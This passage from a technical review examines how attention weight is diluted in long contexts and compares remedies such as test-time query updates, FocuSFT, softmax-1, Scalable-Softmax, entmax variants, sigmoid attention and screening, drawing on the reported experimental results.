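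|---|---|---|---|
| Bank log, 512 tokens | 36.0 / 0.46 | 34.0 / 0.44 | 28.0 / 0.42 |
| Bank log, 2,536 | 6.0 / 0.22 | 5.0 / 0.20 | 14.4 / 0.41 |
| Bank log, 5,120 | 2.5 / 0.11 | 0.8 / 0.03 | 10.0 / 0.36 |
| Bank log, 9,560 | 1.0 / 0.04 | 0.5 / 0.01 | 8.4 / 0.25 |
| Code, 512 | 50.0 / 0.64 | 47.4 / 0.61 | 45.7 / 0.58 |
| Code, 2,050 | 21.6 / 0.38 | 16.2 / 0.29 | 41.6 / 0.51 |
| Code, 7,450 | 17.2 / 0.26 | 10.6 / 0.14 | 28.0 / 0.42 |
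| Code, 10,000 | 10.0 / 0.12 | 3.0 / 0.04 | 20.2 / 0.35 |

Attention mass and accuracy both fall as the text grows, and the query updates keep both higher in every context above 512 tokens. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across unmodified runs, because an intervention moved both quantities in the predicted direction. In the shortest contexts, where there is little dilution to correct, written reasoning does better than the updates.

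The bank log also shows that attention mass on the target is not enough to maintain accuracy. Between 512 and 2,536 tokens, the query updates keep that mass almost constant, at 0.42 and 0.41, but accuracy falls from 28.0% to 14.4%. The task itself may get harder even if the model attends to the right line, because a longer log contains more transactions to check.

In the middle column, the researchers switched off the rotary position encoding without retraining the model, to test whether the encoding caused the falling attention mass. Attention mass and accuracy fell even faster without it, which they take as support for dilution as the main cause. But the model was trained with rotary encoding, so removing it raises the same problem as changing the temperature. The test shows that the decline can happen without the encoding, but not how much the encoding contributes when it is on.

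The attention masses are also puzzlingly large. An average of 0.64 over all heads leaves little weight for sinks and nearby tokens, which usually take a large share.

The updates change the queries of every head in every layer and train the model to predict this particular text. They may therefore help the model adapt to a codebase's style or a document's vocabulary, as well as restore attention to the evidence. Bansal and colleagues compare the method with written reasoning, repeated sampling and beam search, none of which changes weights. Training the queries on a different text of the same kind would help separate general adaptation from better access to the evidence.

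### Fine-tuning against dilution

Query updates have to be repeated for each new text. In *FOCUSFT*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) try to correct attention once, during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on example tasks). They claim that a model learns diluted attention if its attention is diluted during training. When most of the weight goes to a sink, the training signal contains little about the relevant text, so the model doesn't learn to attend to it.

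The score gradient supports the first part of this claim, because training barely changes the score of a token with little weight. Pei and colleagues examined a 4,096-token example after ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B. In it, 30.1% of the response tokens' attention went to the first five tokens and only 13.5% to the content of the prompts and tool results.

Their method, FocuSFT, nests one optimization inside another. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $\phi$ a set of temporary adapters, which are small additions to the multi-layer perceptrons in the top 10 of the 28 layers. For each batch of examples, training goes through four steps:

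1. Reset the adapters so that they have no effect.
2. Take two gradient steps on $\phi$ to improve the model's prediction of the example response, with $\theta$ fixed.
3. With the adapters in place, compute the same prediction loss again and update $\theta$, treating $\phi$ as a constant.
4. Discard the adapters.

The adapters are meant to be a temporary memory of the example that directs attention to its relevant parts, so that $\theta$ learns from a less diluted signal. FocuSFT also lets context tokens attend to later context tokens during training. With the usual one-way attention, only the first tokens are visible from every position, which makes them convenient sinks. At test time, the model uses one-way attention and no adapters.

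Pei and colleagues trained on 3,000 examples of multi-turn tool use and tested on BABILong, which hides simple facts in long stories. They also tested the two parts of the method separately.

| Training | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.2 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 33.0 |
| Adapters only | 82.4 | 72.6 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
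| FocuSFT (both) | 84.4 | 72.8 | 57.6 | 42.8 |

FocuSFT's largest gains were on questions that combine several facts. At 4,000 tokens, accuracy on two-fact questions rose from 51% to 77%. On single-fact questions, which are closest to plain retrieval, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% at 4,000 tokens but fell from 57% to 52% at 16,000. On a task of finding the most common words in a 16,000-token list, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 81.1%.

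In the 4,096-token example, FocuSFT cut the weight on the first five tokens to 0.06% and raised the weight on content to 41.4%. Pei and colleagues attribute the loss of the sink to two-way attention. But two-way attention alone lowered accuracy, and the adapters produced most of the gain without it, so removing the sink can't explain most of the improvement. They compare attention only for ordinary fine-tuning and the full method, so it is unclear how much the adapters alone changed attention.

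The attention maps also include two-way attention between context tokens, which the model doesn't use at test time. They show FocuSFT's attention for a single example during training, and don't show that the evidence gets more weight when the model answers a BABILong question.

The inner optimization doesn't target attention directly. The adapters change what the perceptrons write into the residual stream, which can affect attention in later layers but also changes the content that heads copy. They are also trained on the same response that the model then has to predict, so they alter the learning signal even if no attention weight changes. The results show that this form of training helps on BABILong, but they don't establish that diluted attention is what limited ordinary fine-tuning. Holding the attention weights at their original values during the outer update, while keeping the adapters'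 other effects, would test that claim more directly.

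## Models trained with a different normalization

Changing the softmax in a trained model disrupts what the model has learned. Researchers can avoid this by training a model with a different function from the start. They can also use such models to study the shared denominator, because each function changes the competition among source tokens differently. The comparison is imperfect because each model learns its own queries, keys and values, so it differs from the softmax model in its scores as well as its formula.

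### A constant in the denominator

The smallest change adds 1 to the softmax denominator:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, call this function softmax-1. It gives the same weights as an ordinary softmax with one extra token whose score and value are always zero. The real tokens' weights sum to less than one, so a head can read almost nothing by lowering all their scores. If four real tokens have scores of 3, 2, 0 and 0, their weights sum to 0.97. If those four scores all fall by 5, the weights sum to 0.17, whereas ordinary softmax weights would stay the same.

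The tokens still compete, and raising one token's score lowers another's weight at the same rate as before, $-a_i a_j$. But raising one score is no longer equivalent to lowering all the others by the same amount. In the four-token example, raising B's score by 2 gives B a weight of 0.70, while lowering the other three scores by 2 gives B a weight of 0.65 and leaves more weight on the extra token.

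Kaul and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models that differed only in whether attention used the ordinary softmax or softmax-1. The first token received 46% of all attention with the ordinary softmax and 4% with softmax-1. It was the most attended token for 53% of the combinations of head and query position with the ordinary softmax and 2% with softmax-1. The change did not affect training stability or performance.

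This is good evidence that attention sinks absorb unwanted weight. When no source token is relevant to a head, the head does the least damage by putting its weight on a token that contributes little to its output. The extra token in softmax-1 serves the same purpose.

The first token is a convenient sink because it is the only one that every query position can attend to. Kaul and colleagues tested this by letting the first ten positions attend to later tokens. A sink still formed, but on the fifth token. A sink also formed when they removed the position encoding.

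In the FocuSFT experiment, the first five tokens lost nearly all their attention after training with two-way attention. The move to the fifth token suggests another reading of this result, that some of the lost attention may have moved to a sink elsewhere in the text.

A model can therefore do without a sink if it trains with another outlet for the attention weight. A model that already has a sink may still depend on it, as the recall tests on GPT-2 small suggested. The unusually large activations in GPT-2's residual stream, which researchers have linked to the sink, persisted under softmax-1 even after the sink was gone. Kaul and colleagues traced them mainly to Adam, the algorithm that updates the model's parameters in training.

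The added constant does little to prevent dilution. If 10,000 tokens have a score of 0, adding 1 raises the denominator from 10,000 to 10,001. To leave half its weight unused, a head must lower every score to about −9.2, which is $-\log N$ for $N$ tokens, so leaving weight unused also gets harder as the text grows. A model can instead learn a different constant $e^b$ for each head, with $b$ called a sink logit. The required score is then $b - \log N$, which still falls with length.

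### Scores that grow with the context

Scalable-Softmax keeps the competition but multiplies every score by $c\log N$, where $N$ is the number of source tokens and each head learns its own $c$:

$$a_i = \frac{N^{c s_i}}{\sum_k N^{c s_k}}$$

If the evidence's score is $g$ higher than each of its $N-1$ competitors' scores, its weight is $1/(1+(N-1)N^{-cg})$. As $N$ grows, this weight approaches one if $g > 1/c$ and zero if $g < 1/c$. A fixed gap in the original scores thus produces a margin that grows with $\log N$, which is needed to keep the evidence's weight from shrinking in longer texts.

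When Nakanishi put this function into an already trained model, $c$ started at 0.168, which makes the multiplier average 1 over the training lengths. At this value, a gap of about 6 gives the evidence half the weight at any length. With an ordinary softmax, the required gap grows with length and reaches 9.2 at 10,000 tokens.

The scaling gives more weight to whichever token scores highest, even if it is a distractor. With $c = 0.168$ and 10,000 tokens, the multiplier is 1.55. A distractor that outscores the evidence by 1 gets 4.7 times the evidence's weight, compared with 2.7 times under the ordinary softmax.

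Nakanishi found the logarithm by letting a model learn a separate multiplier for each context length up to 1,024 tokens and fitting a curve to those multipliers. The main comparison used models with 162 million parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Nakanishi fine-tuned them on question answering, then tested whether they could recall a seven-digit number attached to a city's name. The ordinary model failed beyond short contexts, while the Scalable-Softmax model was reasonably accurate up to about ten times the training length. At 8,000 tokens, the ordinary model's heads gave the number almost no weight. Across 100 trials per model, retrieval usually succeeded when at least one head gave the number a large weight.

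Part of this difference may come from a change to the position encoding. Before the long-context tests, Nakanishi raised the base constant of the rotary position encoding 50-fold without retraining. This made the ordinary model worse even at short lengths, so the comparison also measures how well each model tolerates the change.

Switching to Scalable-Softmax after training, or for the last 25,000 of 200,000 steps, improved retrieval, but the model trained with Scalable-Softmax throughout still retrieved much better. A variant with the multiplier $c\log N + b$ had the lowest training loss but retrieved less accurately than plain Scalable-Softmax. Training loss on short texts is therefore a poor guide to which function retrieves best from long ones.

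Too much scaling is also harmful. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* analyses a simplified head in which each token's normalized vector is its own query, key and value, and any two tokens have the same similarity $\rho$. The head multiplies its scores by $\gamma\log N$. When $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, each token spreads its attention over the whole text and all the outputs become nearly identical. When $\gamma$ is above that threshold, each token attends only to itself, so the head moves no information between tokens. With $\rho = 0.5$, the threshold is 2.

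Real attention heads don't all need the same multiplier. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that how fast the multiplier should grow with $N$ depends on how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score. Different assumptions about these counts reproduce the earlier theories, whose rates range from $(\log N)^{1/2}$ to $(\log N)^2$. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, a 120-million-parameter model learned a separate multiplier for each head, and a simple logarithmic curve fitted many of them poorly.

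Sharper attention can also make training less stable. Mudarisov and colleagues point out that when two top scores are nearly tied, a tiny change in the scores can move a lot of weight from one token to the other, and the effect grows as the softmax gets sharper.

Length-dependent scaling is already in use outside these small experiments. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* lists a multiplier of order $\log N$ for the 2023 Qwen models and $(\log N)^2$ for YaRN, a method for extending trained models to longer contexts.

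### Exact zeros for weak competitors

Entmax replaces the exponentials with a threshold. The version in most of these experiments, with its parameter $\alpha$ set to 1.5, is

$$a_i = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}s_i - \tau\right]_+^2$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero, and $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the weights sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, entmax becomes the softmax.

With scores of 3, 2, 0 and 0, $\tau$ is 0.589. A gets a weight of 0.83, B gets 0.17, and C and D get exactly zero. Thousands of additional tokens with scores below 1.18 would also get zero, leaving the weights of A and B unchanged. The result that all weights must shrink in proportion to $1/N$ doesn't apply here, because it assumes a function that is positive for every score.

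Tokens above the threshold still compete. If C's score rises to 2, A's weight falls to 0.74, and B and C get 0.13 each. The ratio of A's weight to B's rises from 4.9 to 5.7, whereas a softmax would keep it constant because the scores of A and B haven't changed.

A token whose score is at least 2 below the top score always gets zero weight at this setting. A token that leads every other token by at least 2 therefore gets all the weight, however long the text is. But a relevant token below the threshold contributes nothing and its score gets no gradient, so training cannot correct the mistake through that head on that example. The spread of scores also tends to grow with the number of tokens, which can make a fixed threshold too strict in long texts.

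*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* addresses this with ASEntmax, which multiplies the scores by $\delta + \beta(\log N)^{\gamma}$ before applying entmax. The values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the head and the query token, so a head's attention can become sharper or less sharp as the text grows. The table gives the accuracy of 420-million-parameter models, trained on contexts of about 2,000 tokens, on a simple task, finding one hidden item.

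| Function | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4 | 94.2 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 99.8 | 99.2 | 92.0 | 75.2 |
| Entmax | 99.8 | 89.0 | 21.6 | 1.2 |
| ASEntmax | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.4 |

Exact zeros alone barely helped, while scaling the scores without exact zeros helped a great deal. ASEntmax did best, but its scaling is also more flexible than that of Scalable-Softmax, so its lead may not come from the zeros. On a harder version of the task at 8,000 tokens, ASEntmax reached only 25.4%, compared with 14.8% for Scalable-Softmax and 0% for softmax.

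Small models trained on artificial tasks give a mixed picture of plain entmax. At 256 times the training length, it scored 66.8% on recalling values from a list, compared with 80.2% for the softmax and 99.0% for ASEntmax. When the task was to reverse a sequence twice the training length, entmax scored 86.0% and the softmax 0%. (The paper also reports a collapse for entmax on copying, but those figures repeat the ones for reversal digit for digit and may be an error.)

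*AdaSplash-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro et al., 2026) tested entmax in larger models, with 1 billion parameters and training contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. It paired each normalization function with rotary encoding and with NAPE, which gives half the heads no position information and makes the other half penalize distance. The RULER benchmark has eight tasks that require finding hidden items and five others, such as counting words and tracking variables. Separate averages for the two groups at 32,000 tokens show where entmax helps.

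| Function and position encoding | Eight retrieval tasks | Five other tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, rotary | 40.3 | 6.6 | 27.3 |
| Entmax, rotary | 32.6 | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Softmax, NAPE | 52.6 | 11.6 | 36.8 |
| Entmax, NAPE | 47.5 | 26.4 | 39.4 |

Entmax was worse than softmax at retrieval with both encodings. Its higher overall score with NAPE came from the other tasks, especially finding the most frequent words, where it scored 45.8 compared with softmax's 3.3. It also did better at learning from examples in the prompt, averaging 62.2 compared with 46.1 at 32,000 tokens. The retrieval results count against the idea that removing weak competitors is enough to fix retrieval, though the models had trained at this length and may already have learned large enough margins over irrelevant text.

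For both functions, changing the position encoding affected the overall score more than changing the normalization did. Rotary encoding makes attention scores rise and fall with distance, and the entmax threshold can reduce the weights at the low points to zero. A head may then be unable to read a relevant token only because of its distance.

Entmax also takes more computation, because it requires a search for $\tau$. The method of Gonçalves and colleagues trains at least as fast as a fast softmax implementation when most blocks of the attention matrix are zero, as often happens in long contexts. They leave a fully optimized version for generating text to future work.

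### Weights that ignore the other tokens

Sigmoid attention removes the coupling between weights. Each weight depends only on the token's own score and a bias $b$:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i+b)}}$$

The weights can sum to any number, so the bias has to keep thousands of small ones from adding up. Nakanishi (2026), in *Screening Is Enough*, sets $b$ to minus the logarithm of the training length and lowers it further for longer texts. When the bias is $-\log N$, the weight becomes

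$$a_i = \frac{1}{1+Ne^{-s_i}}$$

This is almost exactly the softmax weight of a token with $N-1$ competitors that all score 0. The bias reintroduces dilution, which now depends on the length of the text regardless of how the other tokens score.

Suppose the evidence scores 10 and all other tokens score 0. At 4,096 tokens, the evidence has a weight of 0.84 and the other tokens have a total weight of about 1. At 131,072 tokens, keeping the old bias leaves the evidence at 0.84 but raises the others' total to 32. Adjusting the bias brings their total back to 1 but cuts the evidence's weight to 0.14. The others' total is therefore about 38 times the evidence's weight with the old bias and 7 times with the adjusted one.

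The softmax denominator scales every token's contribution by the same factor, so it changes the length of a head's output but not its direction. Deleting the denominator would leave the evidence's contribution just as large relative to the distractors', and a wrong answer among the distractors could still outweigh the right one. The denominator does affect how large the head's output is relative to everything else in the residual stream.

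Screening combines independent weights with exact zeros. It scales every query and key to length 1, so their dot product $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and computes each token's relevance as

$$\left[\max\left(1-\frac{1-x}{r},\,0\right)\right]^2$$

Each head learns a width $r$ between 0 and 1. With $r = 0.5$, a similarity of 0.9 gives a relevance of 0.64, and any similarity of 0.5 or less gives zero. If every token's relevance is zero, no token contributes to the head's output. Most heads also learn a limited window, and tokens outside it contribute nothing.

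Nakanishi compared 12 attention mechanisms in a transformer with about 353 million parameters, keeping the rest of the model and its training the same. Nakanishi trained the models on contexts of 4,096 tokens, then tested whether they could retrieve a number from contexts of up to 131,072 tokens. Each context listed equations such as "A=967892", with one number per letter. The target equation appeared once, and equations for the other 25 letters filled the rest of the context. The models therefore faced many distractors in the same format as the target equation, but there was only one correct answer.

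Screening retrieved the number perfectly at every length and position tested. The softmax, softmax-1, Scalable-Softmax, entmax and sigmoid models lost accuracy rapidly beyond the training length, even with adjustments for longer contexts. Because sigmoid attention also failed, the result shows that independent weights are not enough for accurate retrieval beyond the training length, although sigmoid's adjusted bias also lowers the weight on the evidence as the text grows.

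Screening's success depends on more than its relevance formula. A version with rotary encoding and no learned windows did better than most alternatives beyond the training length, but adding the windows improved it substantially. Retrieval became perfect only when Nakanishi also replaced rotary encoding with a scheme that is turned off in heads with wide windows.

Nakanishi also built Multiscreen, a full language model based on screening. At 286 million parameters, its average retrieval accuracy was 98.8% with the new position scheme and 90.7% with no position encoding. With rotary encoding, the model lost most of its accuracy beyond the training length. All three versions compute relevance independently for each token, so competition for weight can't explain the differences.

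Another test shows that distractors can still do harm through their values. Since the relevances can sum to any number, screening applies a function to the summed values that keeps the length of the sum below 1 without changing its direction. When Nakanishi trained Multiscreen without this step and let the widest heads read the whole text, retrieval worked somewhat beyond the training length and then collapsed at every position. With the step, it stayed nearly perfect. Only one training run omitted the step, but the comparison suggests that the growing size of the sum was itself a problem.

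Tokens no longer compete for weight, but limiting the length of the head's output brings back some coupling, because one token's contribution can reduce another's. If $h$ is the sum of the values, each weighted by its relevance, the head outputs $h\tanh\lVert h\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$. Evidence that contributes a vector of length 1 to $h$ adds 0.76 to the output when it is alone. If distractors contribute a vector of length 3 at right angles to it, the evidence adds only 0.32, even though its relevance hasn't changed.

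The full Multiscreen model did not lose general ability. With 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 53.7% on nine standard tests, compared with 52.4% for a transformer of the same size. The two models also differ in their gates, normalization steps and learning rate, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of screening alone.

Differences in setup may explain why Scalable-Softmax and entmax did poorly in Nakanishi's comparison despite the earlier gains. The Scalable-Softmax model that retrieved well used a different adjustment to its rotary encoding, and ASEntmax combined NAPE with learned scaling, whereas Nakanishi tested plain entmax with rotary encoding. These comparisons therefore rank combinations of a normalization and a position encoding. They also used models with at most about 1 billion parameters, and Nakanishi trained each of the 12 mechanisms only once, so the rankings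 could change with larger models or different random seeds.
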